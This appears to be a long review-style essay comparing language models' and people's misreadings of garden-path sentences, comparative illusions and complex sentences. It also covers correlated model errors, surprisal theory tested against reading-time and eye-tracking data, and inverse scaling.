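Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models with downloadable weights, using simple classifiers that read from a model's internal activity whether it treats a claim as true. With one type of classifier, the correlation between models' errors was 0.36 within the same family and 0.26 across families. The share of false claims on which models made the same error differed only slightly, at 9.8% within families and 8.9% across them. With another type of classifier, that share was slightly lower within families (8.4%) than across them (8.9%).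 Errors in these internal readings were at least as correlated as errors in the models' text answers, so the resemblance isn't limited to what models write.

### Counting models as evidence

A paper that tests twenty models and finds the same misreading in all of them seems to have replicated its result twenty times. Correlated errors make the real number much smaller. A standard formula estimates how many independent solvers a group is worth, where n is the number of solvers and r is the average correlation between their errors:

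effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine models whose errors had an average correlation of 0.39 were worth about 2.2 independent models. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when unrelated errors would have produced fewer than one such item. In *SynthAVE* (2026), 21 combinations of models and prompts were worth about 2.6 independent ones. Adding more models soon stops helping, because the effective number can never exceed 1/r, where r is the average correlation between the models' errors. At a correlation of 0.39, that limit is below three.

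People's errors also overlap, but perhaps less than language models' errors do. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini forecast 568 events, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. The paper gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. That range comes from other research, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that three people would provide more independent evidence than three chatbots.

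The formula also assumes that the tested models are a fair sample of the models we want to know about, and they usually aren't. Nearly all of them are transformers trained on overlapping internet text, and some were trained partly on one another's output. If they all misread the deer sentence, the cause could be predicting language in general or the text they have in common. Testing another twenty similar models can't show which. Hou and colleagues partly allow for this by treating each family of models as a unit when they calculate confidence intervals, but different families share much of their training text too.

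To learn about models in general, researchers need models that differ in the right ways, and a different design may not be enough. In a preliminary analysis, Goel and colleagues found that even using models based on Mamba, an alternative to the transformer, might not make errors much more varied. Changing the training data is more promising. Researchers can find out whether a humanlike error requires human examples by studying a network trained only on sums, or only on sentences without agreement errors, but not by studying any number of ordinary chatbots.

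## Whether models misread the sentences that people misread

Someone who reads the garden-path sentence "While Bill hunted the deer ran into the woods" and says that Bill hunted the deer may have misread it or made a sensible guess. To separate the two, Christianson and colleagues compared it with "While Bill hunted the pheasant the deer ran into the woods", where "hunted" already has an object, so the deer can't be it. They showed such sentences one word at a time to 36 students, who wrongly said that Bill hunted the deer 47.6% of the time after the garden-path version and 26.2% after the pheasant version.

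Another 36 students saw each sentence whole and read it at their own pace. They made fewer errors on both versions (36.1% and 13.5%), but the gap between the versions hardly changed, at 23 percentage points instead of 21. Later experiments have shown sentences to people one word at a time while giving models the whole sentence. This difference in presentation probably raises people's error rates overall, but it doesn't seem to add much to the garden-path effect.

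Longer phrases made the error more likely. Among the students who read whole sentences, errors rose from 28.6% after "the deer" to 43.7% after "the deer that was brown and graceful". The same extra words raised errors much less in the pheasant version, from 10.7% to 16.3%. Christianson and colleagues think a wrong reading becomes harder to give up the longer someone has held it. Errors fell when the end of the sentence made the wrong reading unlikely, for example when the deer paced in a zoo.

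Readers could keep misinterpreting a sentence because they never work out the right structure, or because they work it out without fully erasing the wrong one. In *Lingering misinterpretations of garden path sentences arise from competing syntactic representations*, Slattery, Sturt and colleagues (2013) tracked readers' eye movements to test these two explanations. They concluded that readers do build the right structure, but that traces of the wrong one remain.

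### Hunting deer, hunting children and washing dogs

Amouyal and colleagues tested three explanations for why these sentences mislead people, and asked whether models go wrong for the same reasons. All three explanations could be true at once.

Undoing a wrong structure may be hard. If so, people should do better when the clauses swap places, because "The deer ran into the woods while the man hunted" never suggests the wrong structure. Or people may connect the man with the deer because men hunt deer, in which case changing "deer" to "child" should help. Or "hunted" may leave people looking for something that was hunted. "Washed" shouldn't have this effect, because "the boy washed" can mean that he washed himself.

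The researchers tested these ideas on 228 sentences, some based on Christianson and colleagues' and the rest newly written. Each of 4,560 people read only one sentence, so nobody could learn the trick from earlier ones. Each word was on screen for 0.4 seconds, and people then had five seconds to answer one question. Each model received four worked examples, none of them a garden path, followed by the whole sentence. Its score was the average probability it gave to the right answer, so a score of 68% doesn't mean it got 68% of the questions right.

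People correctly answered 95.4% of simple questions such as "Did the deer run into the woods?" On questions about the tempting wrong reading, they averaged 37.0%, and the best model, OpenAI's o1-preview, averaged 78%. Both averages include the reordered sentences, which contain no garden path, so the separate figures for garden-path and reordered sentences are more informative.

| Sentence | People | Gemma 2 9B | GPT-4 | o1-preview |
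|---|---|---|---|---|
| While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods. | 13.3% | 14.9% | 8.7% | 68.0% |
| The deer ran into the woods while the man hunted. | 19.8% | 22.4% | 15.7% | 43.6% |
| While the man hunted the child ran into the woods. | 48.0% | 36.4% | 62.0% | 88.9% |
| The child ran into the woods while the man hunted. | 56.0% | 55.0% | 82.7% | 91.6% |
| While the boy washed the dog barked loudly. | 30.4% | 20.3% | 22.3% | 91.7% |
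| The dog barked loudly while the boy washed. | 63.7% | 46.2% | 82.5% | 99.2% |

(Each row gives one example of its kind, and the percentages are averages over all sentences of that kind.)

The human results gave some support to all three explanations. Changing the deer to a child made the biggest difference. How often a verb takes an object on Wikipedia made almost no difference, which fits poorly with the theory that readers rely on such frequencies.

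Gemma and GPT-4 had trouble with roughly the same kinds of sentence as people did. When the six kinds are ranked by difficulty, the correlation with people is 0.89 for Gemma, 0.94 for GPT-4 and 0.77 for o1-preview. With only six kinds, a high correlation can come partly from luck and partly from a model's sensitivity to plausibility, such as whether a man is hunting deer or children. GPT-4 also had an advantage, because the researchers used its ratings to decide which sentences were plausible. That may have exaggerated the difference between the deer and children sentences in its results.

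Amouyal and colleagues also ranked all the individual sentences by difficulty. In each family of models, the larger models' rankings were closer to people's. This is stronger evidence than the ranking of the six kinds, but part of the agreement still comes from differences between kinds, such as the one between the deer and children sentences, because the ranking mixes all six together. Only ten people answered each question, so the human score for a single sentence is typically off by about 15 percentage points. The paper doesn't report the best match a model could achieve against these scores, so it's hard to say how close the larger models came to it.

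The researchers also couldn't find out why people did better on some sentences than on others. They looked for differences themselves, asked o1-pro to look, and tried several measurements from models. The surprisal (unexpectedness) of the word that exposes the wrong reading, such as "ran", correlated at just 0.01 with people's accuracy, so it is evidently not enough to explain what makes a sentence misleading.

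### Bad readers or sensible guessers

The sentence leaves open whether the man hunted the deer, so counting every "yes" as an error makes people's reading of the deer sentences look much worse than it is.

People said yes about 87% of the time after a garden path like the deer sentence, and about 80% of the time when the clauses were reversed. The garden path added less than 7 percentage points, which was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.065). Most people who said that the man hunted the deer would probably have said so after any sentence about a hunter and a fleeing deer.

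The washing sentences are much better evidence, because "yes" is plainly wrong there. People got these questions wrong 70% of the time after the garden path and 36% of the time after the reordered version, a gap of 33 points. The gap was 26 points for Gemma, 60 for GPT-4, and less than 8 for o1-preview. People, Gemma and GPT-4 were all much more likely to answer that the boy washed the dog when "the dog" came right after "washed".

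With the deer sentences, o1-preview, unlike people, was right more often after the garden path (68.0%) than after the reordered version (43.6%). A model that was falling for the garden path would show the opposite. One possible explanation, which the experiment doesn't test, is that a strange sentence prompts a reasoning model to analyse the grammar when it would otherwise guess.

Models can also get humanlike or even superhuman scores without reading the sentence. The right answer to all of these questions was "no", so a model that favours "no" will do well. A version of OLMo-7B saved near the very start of training scored between 64.9% and 66.5% on each of the six kinds of sentence. That is better than people on all six, but its scores hardly depended on the sentence. An early version of the smaller OLMo-1B scored around 15% or 16% on all six kinds, presumably because it favoured "yes".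 That is close to people's 13.3% on the deer sentences. Researchers therefore have to check that a model's score changes when the sentence does.

Some models pass this check and still do badly. Gemma 2 27B scored 57.0% on garden paths like the deer sentence before instruction training and 6.0% afterwards. It still scored 90.1% on reordered washing sentences, so it hadn't merely learned to say yes. Amouyal and colleagues report that instruction training slightly improved accuracy overall, despite Gemma's drop on these garden paths.

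### Asking for a paraphrase or a picture

Amouyal and colleagues avoided the problem with "yes" by having the models split each sentence into two instead of answering a question. The correct split for the deer sentence is "The man hunted. The deer ran into the woods."

Almost all the models were right more than 90% of the time on reordered sentences. Many of these models had answered that the man hunted the deer, so they could apparently separate what the sentence stated from what it suggested. Every model did worse on garden paths, where a typical mistake puts the deer in the same sentence as "hunted". This is good evidence that the garden path itself misleads models, but a model can split a reordered sentence like "The deer ran into the woods while the man hunted" by cutting it at "while", without understanding it.

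The two tests agreed reasonably well. When a model split one garden path correctly and another incorrectly, there was on average about a 70% chance that it had given the right answer a higher probability for the first, where 50% would mean no connection. The models did best on sentences such as the one about the man and the child. The researchers suggest that a model wouldn't write "The man hunted the child" because the sentence is too unlikely. If so, some of these successes came from avoiding an improbable sentence rather than from reading correctly.

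They also gave the sentences to DALL-E 3, an image generator, and sorted its pictures by hand. For sentences like the one about the deer, the wrong reading (a man hunting a deer that is running away) appeared in 80.0% of pictures for the garden-path version and 75.6% for the reordered version. For sentences like the one about the dog, it appeared in 75.0% and 20.8%. As with people, reordering made little difference for the hunting sentences but a large one for the washing sentences. It is hard to draw a hunter and a deer without suggesting a hunt, so the washing sentences are again more reliable evidence.

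### How people's scores depend on the test

People did much better in 2001. They were right 56.0% of the time on short garden paths like the deer sentence, compared with 13.3% in the newer experiment. Amouyal and colleagues put this down to practice, because each of the earlier students read 134 sentences and could adapt to the task. (Their comparison also sets their reordered sentences beside a 78.6% from 2001, but that figure matches the pheasant version, so it's of little use here.)

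Gemma 2 9B scored 14.9%, almost the same as the more recent human participants and far worse than the earlier ones. Whether a model counts as humanlike could therefore depend on which human experiment it is compared with. Comparing the gap between garden-path and control sentences is safer than comparing the scores themselves, though the gap also varied between experiments.

### Seven kinds of difficult sentence

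*Comparing human and language models sentence processing difficulties on complex structures* (Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant, 2026) extended the comparison to seven kinds of sentence. Four are garden paths, such as "The complex houses married soldiers", in which "houses" turns out to be the verb. The other three have multiple negatives, clauses nested inside clauses, or two similar nouns that are easy to mix up. Each difficult sentence had an easier counterpart, such as "The complex housed married soldiers".

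The researchers tested 31 models. The strongest was GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. Its reasoning can't be switched off, so they ran it at low and high effort. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for people and GPT-5, with the garden paths in the first four rows.

| Example and question | People | GPT-5, low effort | GPT-5, low effort, easier version | GPT-5, high effort |
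|---|---|---|---|---|
| While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods. Did the man hunt the deer? | 13.3% | 32% | 27% | 87% |
| The complex houses married soldiers. Are there complex houses? | 18.5% | 45% | 80% | 81% |
| The policeman saw the lights were off. Did the policeman see the lights? | 29.7% | 45% | 53% | 92% |
| The chef hired last month worked overtime. Did the chef hire someone? | 41.7% | 65% | 98% | 94% |
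| No head injury is too trivial to be ignored. Can you ignore head injuries? | 28.0% | 83% | 94% | 82% |
| The man that the teacher that the student liked called sat. Who did the student like? | 32.3% | 98% | 95% | 98% |
| The banker that the barber praised climbed the mountain. Did the barber climb the mountain? | 36.9% | 100% | 100% | 99% |

Nearly everyone takes the head-injury sentence to mean that no head injury should be ignored. Its literal meaning is that no injury is so trivial that it can't be ignored, so all of them can be ignored. The scoring therefore counts the absurd literal answer, "yes", as right.

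At low effort, GPT-5 averaged 46.8% on the garden paths and 93.7% on the other three kinds. People's averages were much closer, at 25.8% and 32.4%. Amouyal and colleagues conjecture that the two groups make different demands. Nested clauses and similar nouns strain working memory, the ability to keep several things in mind at once, and models have far more of it than people. A garden path requires the reader to discard a wrong interpretation, and more memory doesn't help with that. The conjecture fits the finding that people build the right structure without erasing the wrong one, but the researchers say it still needs testing.

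The easier versions suggest that the divide is smaller than it looks. GPT-5 averaged only 64.5% on the easier counterparts of the garden paths, so it still made about two thirds as many errors without the garden path. The deer and policeman questions share the familiar problem that their official answers are debatable. Someone who sees that the lights are off, for example, has arguably seen the lights. The answer to who climbed the mountain is hard to dispute. Part of the gap between 46.8% and 93.7% therefore comes from questions with debatable answers.

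The results for the chef and the married soldiers are harder to explain away. Their questions have definite answers, and GPT-5 did 33 to 35 points worse on the garden-path versions than on the easier ones. A general habit of saying yes can't account for this, because GPT-5 rejected the barber as the mountaineer every time. At low effort, GPT-5 does seem to have misread some of the sentences that people misread.

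### What more reasoning changes

With more reasoning effort, GPT-5's average on garden paths rose from 46.8% to 88.5%, while its average on the other kinds barely moved. This fits the idea that a model has to discard a wrong reading, since reasoning lets it go back over the sentence. Reasoning may also lead a model to treat the question as a test of grammar and answer "no" where it would otherwise have made a sensible guess. Both probably contribute, but the second can't explain the whole improvement, because GPT-5 also gained 29 points on the chef sentences.

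Reasoning helped other models less. OpenAI's o3 improved by 21 points on garden paths like the deer sentence, but o4-mini improved by only 2. Small models often got worse. Qwen3 8B lost 27 points on these garden paths, although it gained 20 on sentences with nested clauses and 23 on those with similar nouns. Telling a model to "think harder" therefore doesn't guarantee that it will recover from a wrong reading.

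Researchers could test the memory conjecture by giving a model a second task, such as arithmetic, while it reads. If the conjecture is right, the extra load should impair its comprehension of sentences with nested clauses more than of garden-path sentences. Giving people more time would also help. They had the same five seconds as before and scored below chance (50%) even on the yes-or-no question about the barber. Some of the memory advantage attributed to models may exist because they had the sentence in front of them and people didn't.

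The study did not test any version of Claude or Gemini, and OpenAI has since released stronger models than GPT-5. Given GPT-5's scores at high effort, a current model that reasons before answering would probably make few of these mistakes, though it might still misread longer or less familiar sentences.

### A passing resemblance

Larger models also ranked the seven kinds of sentence more like people did. The closest match was o4-mini, with a correlation of 0.93. That figure is less impressive because it is the highest among 31 models and is based on only seven kinds of sentence.

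The researchers compared how models did on each difficult sentence and on its easier version, and found that models could become more like people as they improved, then less. Weak models did badly on both versions. Somewhat stronger ones did worse on the difficult version, as people do, and the strongest did well on both. Amouyal and colleagues call the middle stage the "sweet spot", and how strong a model has to be to reach it depends on the kind of sentence. Most of OpenAI's models were past it on sentences like the one about the banker.

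Some of this is arithmetic, since a model that makes no errors can't make more of them on harder sentences. But it explains how researchers can disagree in good faith about whether models read like people. The same test could lead to opposite conclusions when run on a model from 2023 and a model from 2025, or on one model at two levels of effort.

The deer sentences, the most famous example in this field, broke the pattern most often. In Meta's Llama 3.2 family, the two smallest models did better when the clauses were reordered and the two largest did worse. The researchers suspect that the human difference on these sentences is too small to expect models to reproduce it reliably. If so, the deer sentences may be among the least useful for comparing people with models.

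### A model that reads in both directions

A GPT-style model's internal record of "the deer" depends only on the words up to that point, so it can't take the later word "ran" into account. The model can't revise that record, so it has to correct any mistake while processing later words. This could plausibly lead such models to make the same mistakes as people, even when they receive the whole sentence at once.

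BERT, a model that Google released in 2018, learned to fill in missing words using the text on both sides, so "ran" can influence how it represents "the deer" from the start. If one-way reading fully explained garden-path errors, BERT should avoid them.

Irwin, Wilson and Marantz (2023), in *BERT Shows Garden Path Effects*, found that BERT-style models answered some questions about garden-path sentences badly and confused who did what. The models did no better than people, even though they had access to the whole sentence. So the misreading can't depend entirely on reading the words in order, at least in models.

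Irwin and colleagues say that the errors align "for the most part with human performance", but Amouyal and colleagues cite the same paper as a case where a model's error pattern differs from people's. Both descriptions can be right, because a model can struggle with the same sentences as people without making all the same mistakes. The claim that "models fall for garden paths too" is therefore too vague to show whether a model's errors are humanlike.

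### More people have been to Russia than I have

Some sentences seem fine until you try to say what they mean. "More people have been to Russia than I have" appears to compare two numbers, but "I have" doesn't give a second number. Linguists call these comparative illusions, or Escher sentences, after M. C. Escher's impossible staircases. They test a different kind of misreading because they have no correct structure for the reader to find.

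In *Language models demonstrate the good-enough processing seen in humans*, Cong and Rayz used three versions of such a sentence. "More Brazilians made sandwiches than Americans did" is an ordinary comparison. Changing "Americans" to "the Americans" produces a strong illusion, and "the American" produces a weak one. In earlier research, people rated the acceptability of these versions at about 6.5, 5.5 and 4.5 on average, on a seven-point scale.

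GPT-4o-mini rated them in the same order but hardly distinguished between them, giving 5.55, 5.50 and 5.10. The 0.05 difference between the ordinary sentence and the strong illusion is far too small to be meaningful, since ratings within each group typically varied by about 0.6. The model rated other unacceptable sentences much lower, at 3.05 on average, so it apparently misread the strong illusion even more completely than people did.

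Cong and Rayz then asked 24 people and the model who had made fewer sandwiches. After the strong illusion, 90.7% of the people's answers and 88.9% of the model's were "The Americans". After the weak one, 93.4% of the people's answers and 75.0% of the model's were "The American". Hardly anyone chose "None of the above". A simple program that copied the words before "did" would also match people very well, so the apparent close match doesn't show whether people and the model both read shallowly or both copied words, although copying may be a form of shallow reading.

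Surprisal matched human judgments less closely. Across a set of mostly older models, the word "did" had the lowest surprisal in the strong illusion, a higher one in the ordinary comparison, and the highest in the weak illusion. If lower surprisal meant greater acceptability, the models would rank the nonsensical sentence above the sensible one, which people don't do. But the surprisal of "did" also depends on how often it follows phrases like "the Americans", so it's only a rough measure of how acceptable the whole sentence is to a model.

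The title of the paper therefore claims more than the experiments support. Cong and Rayz found humanlike answers when they prompted one model, and an unhumanlike ranking when they measured probabilities, mostly in other models. They conclude that models form quick, shallow interpretations and don't repair faulty sentences the way people sometimes do. The claim about shallow interpretations is plausible, but the claim about repair needs a test in which repairing the sentence and copying from it would produce different answers.

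### What each view can claim

These results are hard to reconcile with the strongest version of the view that models are unlike human minds. If that version were right, errors should look less human as models improve, yet larger models tended to have trouble with the same sentences as people. The results also count against the actress argument. Falsely believing that the chef hired someone doesn't help a model predict text, but GPT-5 still made that mistake about a third of the time at low effort. Such errors nearly disappeared at high effort, but this supports the view only a little, because people might also do better if they could study the sentence for a minute. The results don't weaken the view's more modest claim, that a shared error needn't have a shared cause, because a yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer.

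The best evidence for shared processing comes from the sentences about washing and the chef. These have definite answers, and both people and models do much worse when the wording suggests the wrong structure. But a system that merely joined neighbouring words would also infer from "washed the dog" that somebody washed the dog.

The 2001 experiments suggest a way to test this. People made more errors after "the deer that was brown and graceful" than after "the deer", apparently because they had held the wrong reading for longer. In both versions "hunted" stands right next to "the deer", so a system that only joined adjacent words wouldn't obviously do worse on the longer one. If models also did worse with the longer phrase, but not in the pheasant version, the case for shared processing would be considerably stronger. Neither of the studies by Amouyal and colleagues varied the length this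 way.

The view that errors come from training and testing explains the most results, including the early OLMo model that beat people by favouring "no" and the collapse of Gemma's scores after instruction training. It also predicts that models will avoid wrong readings that would be unlikely text, such as a man hunting a child, and they do. But people avoid those readings too, so this result doesn't favour the view over shared processing. The chef sentence is the hardest for it to explain. The easier version has the same question and official answer, so neither the scoring nor a preference for "yes" can explain why GPT-5 got 98% on that version and 65% on the garden path. Something about how the model reads the sentence must be responsible, whether or not people read it the same way.

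## Whether models find hard what slows readers down

A comprehension question comes after the sentence, so the answer can't show which word caused the trouble. Psychologists look for that word by timing people as they read. A word that exposes a wrong reading, such as "ran" in the deer sentence, usually slows readers down. If a model's predictions are like a reader's, the model should give the same word a probability low enough to account for the delay.

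### Surprisal theory

According to surprisal theory, which John Hale proposed in 2001 and Roger Levy developed in 2008, the effort a person needs to process a word depends on how unexpected the word is. Each extra bit of surprisal should add the same amount of reading time, whether the sentence is simple or misleading.

In "Even though the girl phoned the instructor was very upset", readers slow down at "was", which rules out the reading in which the girl phoned the instructor. Older theories explain this delay in two stages. Readers keep only one structure in mind, or a few, and when none of them fits the next word, they have to stop and build another. In surprisal theory, there is only one stage, in which readers keep every possible structure in mind and give each a probability. "Was" fits only an improbable structure, so it is improbable too, and readers slow down as they would at any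 other improbable word.

The one-stage account is simpler but easier to refute, because it predicts how long the delay should be. Van Schijndel and Linzen (2021) give an example in *Single-Stage Prediction Models Do Not Explain the Magnitude of Syntactic Disambiguation Difficulty*. One earlier experiment had found a delay of 70 milliseconds in sentences like this, and another had found that each bit of surprisal adds about 4 milliseconds, so the delay would require 70/4 = 17.5 extra bits. This means "was" would have to be 2^17.5, or about 185,000, times less probable without a comma after "phoned" than with one.

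Researchers can estimate a word's probability by asking people to guess how a sentence continues, but measuring a probability this small might take millions of people, so they use language models instead. The test then assumes that surprisal theory is right about people and that the model's expectations are close to theirs. If a prediction fails, either assumption could be wrong.

### From bits to milliseconds

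In a typical test, people read a mixture of ordinary sentences, garden paths and matching sentences that don't mislead the reader. The researchers use only the ordinary sentences to estimate how many milliseconds each bit of surprisal adds to reading time, after allowing for each word's length, frequency and position. They then calculate how much higher the surprisal of the critical word, the one that exposes the wrong reading, is in the garden path than in the matching sentence. Multiplying the two numbers gives a predicted delay, which they compare with the measured one. Ordinary text alone isn't enough for this test, because it contains so few garden paths that a model could predict reading times well across a whole newspaper and still fail on them.

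Van Schijndel and Linzen ran this test with older, recurrent networks and reading times from online participants, who pressed a key to reveal each word (self-paced reading). People slowed by an average of 28 milliseconds in sentences like the one about the instructor, and by 15 milliseconds in sentences like "The employees understood the contract would be changed". Surprisal predicted a delay in both, but it underestimated both delays and wrongly predicted a longer one for the contract sentences.

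The experiments behind those figures were too small to compare different kinds of sentence reliably. Huang, Arehalli and colleagues (2024), in *Large-scale benchmark yields no evidence that language model surprisal explains syntactic disambiguation*, therefore had 2,000 people each read all seven constructions in the benchmark, with 220 to 440 readings of each sentence. Surprisal again underestimated the delays and got the order of difficulty wrong. It also only partly explained why some sentences of the same kind were harder than others.

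One of the constructions appears in "The girl fed the lamb was upset because she asked for beef", where someone fed the girl lamb. People took over 300 milliseconds longer to read "was" and the next two words than in the version with "who was fed". Surprisal from GPT-2 was only about 4 bits higher, as Timkey, Dillon and Linzen (2026) recount in *Why are language models less surprised than humans?* At roughly 2 milliseconds of reading time per bit, that predicts a delay of 8 milliseconds, which is nearly 40 times too small.

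### Reading on and going back

In ordinary self-paced reading, people can't return to earlier words, so each word has a single reading time that combines everything that happens there. Eye tracking gives a more detailed record. For *Eye movements reveal a dissociation between prediction and structural processing difficulty*, Timkey, Huang and colleagues (2026) tracked the eye movements of 424 native English speakers. Each person read 52 test sentences and 40 ordinary ones from news and fiction. The researchers excluded people who blinked too much or did badly on questions about the ordinary sentences, leaving 368. One garden path began "Because the suspect changed the file deserves further investigation", and its control had a comma after "changed".

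The researchers used four measures, all of which start when the reader's eyes first land on a word:

- the time spent on the word when the eyes then move forward
- how often the eyes move back to an earlier word instead
- the time spent on the word before the eyes move back
- the total time until the reader gets past the word, including rereading, on the occasions when the eyes move back.

They then tried to predict each measure from 409 sets of surprisal values from models of many designs and sizes, including snapshots of the same model at different points in training. The table shows the extra difficulty of garden paths compared with their controls, averaged over three kinds.

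| Measure | People, critical word | Closest prediction | People, next word | Closest prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time on the word before moving forward | 17 ms | 12 ms | 16 ms | 12 ms |
| How often readers went back | 92% more | 8% more | 102% more | 21% more |
| Time to get past the word after going back | 313 ms | 29 ms | 584 ms | 29 ms |

Surprisal predicted the delay fairly well when readers moved on, but failed badly when they went back to earlier words. Readers who went back from the word after the critical one took an extra 584 milliseconds to get past it, while the largest prediction was 29 milliseconds. Three families of models predicted that readers would get past that word sooner in garden-path sentences. Readers also spent 51 milliseconds longer on a word before going back from it, while the largest prediction was 6 milliseconds.

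A similar split appeared in sentences that are hard without being garden paths. People find "the bus driver who the kids followed" harder than "the bus driver who followed the kids". The extra forward reading time at the "the" before "kids" was 17 milliseconds, close to GPT-2's prediction of 14. But people looked back from "kids" to earlier words 154% more often, while the largest prediction was 24%.

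GPT-2's success in predicting forward reading is less certain than its failure in predicting rereading. The 17-millisecond delay could plausibly be anywhere from 6 to 27 milliseconds, so a fairly poor prediction could still have fallen within that range. In one kind of garden path, people slowed by 33 milliseconds at the next word, three times as much as GPT-2 predicted. Timkey and colleagues also had too little data to test whether surprisal could predict which individual sentences would cause the longest delays.

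Sorting the readings by where the eyes moved next may also have improved surprisal's match to the data. Readers who moved straight on probably include many who never misinterpreted the sentence or never noticed a problem. If so, surprisal matches forward reading partly because the most difficult readings are in the other group. This fits the researchers' suggestion that garden-path sentences cause a large slowdown only some of the time.

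### Changing the formula or the model

Perhaps surprisal is the right measure and the researchers converted it into time incorrectly. They assumed that each bit adds the same amount of reading time, but very surprising words might slow readers disproportionately. Timkey and colleagues tested this by comparing words with similar surprisal in ordinary sentences and garden paths. For words between 12 and 15 bits, readers who went back took an average of 802 milliseconds to get past the following word in ordinary sentences, and 1,840 in garden paths. No formula that uses surprisal alone can predict both times. This difference is better evidence against surprisal theory than the underestimated delays, because it doesn't depend on any particular number of milliseconds per bit.

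The original formula would require absurdly low probabilities. Even on a generous estimate of 12.4 milliseconds per bit, the critical word would need about 34 more bits of surprisal in the garden path than in the control to predict the low end of the measured range. That would make it some 17 billion times less probable. The model behind the 12.4-millisecond estimate gave no word in the test sentences more than 25 bits.

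Models with more parameters and more training predicted smaller garden-path effects, which made the match with people worse. The study included no recent chatbots, but this trend gives little reason to expect their surprisal to fit better. Models that randomly forget earlier words and models that build explicit grammatical structures didn't improve the match either.

### Too many readings at once

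A model might be less surprised than a person because it keeps more readings of the sentence in play. The probability of the next word is an average over those readings, weighted by how likely each one is:

P(word) = sum over readings of P(reading) × P(word | reading)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gives the wrong reading of "The girl fed the lamb" a 90% chance and the right one 10%. The next word, "was", has a probability of 1 in 10 under the right reading and 1 in 10,000 under the wrong one. The weighted average is about 0.01, nearly all of it from the right reading, which gives a surprisal of 6.6 bits. For a reader who had dropped the right reading altogether, the surprisal would be 13.3 bits.

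To test this explanation in *Why are language models less surprised than humans?*, Timkey and colleagues used networks that predict both the words of a sentence and its grammatical structure. This let them set how many structures a network could keep at once, from 1 to 1,000. As they expected, keeping fewer structures generally led to larger garden-path effects, and the effects were largest with between 2 and 10. (With only one, the network's analyses were so poor that the critical word was improbable even in the control sentences.)

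The predicted delays were still far too short, and they remained so when the researchers removed every structure that fitted the right reading, leaving the network with only the wrong one. The invented example suggests why. Dropping the right reading adds 6.7 bits, which at 2 milliseconds per bit adds about 13 milliseconds to the predicted delay, whereas people were delayed by hundreds of milliseconds.

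The explanation has another problem. On ordinary sentences, surprisal fitted human reading times better when the networks kept more structures, though keeping more than about 25 helped little. If people could hold only a few structures in mind, a small number should have worked best for both kinds of sentence.

### A separate stage of repair

These failures make a two-stage account more attractive. *Deconstructing sentence disambiguation by joint latent modeling of reading paradigms* (Paape, Linzen and Vasishth, 2026) presents a statistical model of a reader who sometimes has to repair a sentence. The simulated reader may or may not be paying attention, and may or may not misinterpret the sentence. A misled reader either rereads the text or pauses to rethink it. The reader may also answer "yes" to a question as a sensible guess, even after understanding the sentence correctly.

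The researchers used six experiments to estimate how likely each of these events was and how much time it added. The experiments used eye tracking, two kinds of self-paced reading (one let people go back) and a task called Maze, in which people build a sentence by choosing between two possible next words. Taking the wrong reading added only 11 to 18 milliseconds, but silent rethinking added 441 to 494. Garden-path wording made people 42 to 55 percentage points more likely to be misled. An average delay can therefore be misleading, because it mixes people who barely slowed down with people who stopped for nearly half a second.

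The repair model predicted held-out data much better than surprisal from the smallest GPT-2 did. It improved on a simple baseline by 9,114 on a standard statistical score, compared with 2,191 for surprisal. Combining the two raised the improvement to 9,453, so a word's predictability still seems to matter a little after accounting for repair.

The researchers gave the repair model information about which sentences were the misleading versions, while the surprisal values were based on the text alone. Part of the repair model's lead therefore comes from this extra information. But much of its lead was on readings with long delays or rereading, where a repair stage should help.

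### Both readings inside a model

Counting the readings that an ordinary language model keeps open is harder, because nobody builds them into it. In *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, Hanna and Mueller (2024) looked for them in two small models, Pythia-70m and Gemma 2 2B. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into thousands of simpler patterns called features. For example, some features were active on the subjects of clauses and others on objects.

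The sentence opening "After the politician signed the bill" could continue with a comma, which makes the bill the thing signed, or with "was", which makes it the subject of a new clause. Pythia gave the comma a higher probability. To check that the features affected this result, the researchers switched the subject features on at "bill" and the object features off. This made "was" more probable than the comma, while changing the same number of random features had no effect.

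Without any interference, features for both readings were active at once. In a separate test, a small network trained to identify grammatical relations from the model's activity also gave both readings a moderate probability. These results support the idea that models keep several readings open, though this doesn't explain the size of the human delay.

Hanna and Mueller then asked Gemma yes-or-no questions about complete garden paths. Half the correct answers were "yes", so always giving the same answer would score 50%. Gemma got 83.3% right on sentences like "The guitarist knew the song was too long" and 70.9% on sentences like the one about the politician. But it barely used the features that had tracked the two readings, and the researchers found no new grammatical features that might reflect a fresh analysis. Many of the features that most influenced its answers favored "yes" or "no",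 including some that usually respond to phrases such as "Of course".

This may explain why a model can handle a sentence's grammar well when predicting the next word but answer a question about it badly. But the analysis was incomplete. On a scale where 1 means the selected features reproduce the whole model's behavior, Pythia's features scored 0.20 for one kind of sentence and 3.48 for the other. The researchers concede that they may have missed a process of reanalysis in Gemma. They also didn't let Gemma reason before answering, though reasoning greatly improved GPT-5's answers about garden paths.

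### Why better predictors can fit readers worse

For years, models that were better at predicting the next word in ordinary text were also better at predicting how long people would look at that word. Around 2022, researchers began to find the opposite among stronger models, a pattern they call inverse scaling. In one set of experiments, models trained on about 2 billion tokens, a tiny amount by current standards, predicted reading times best.

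Oh and Linzen (2025), in *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman*, trace the problem partly to models' knowledge. Someone reading that Elvis Presley was born in the city of Tupelo may not know or remember the name, but a large model predicts it. Children hear or read at most about 100 million words by the age of 12, while Meta trained Llama 3 on up to 15 trillion, or 150,000 times as many. Consistent with this explanation, models predict proper names much better than people do, and the gap grows with model size.

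A more mundane explanation is that the models had already seen the test passages, many of which are available online. In *The Inverse Scaling Effect of Pre-Trained Language Model Surprisal*, Oh, Zhu and Schuler (2025) trained models of three sizes on text that shared no more than 11 consecutive tokens with any test passage. The larger models still fitted reading times worse in all five collections. Training the models on the test passages made the pattern stronger. Seeing the passages in training can therefore exaggerate inverse scaling, but it doesn't seem to be the main cause.

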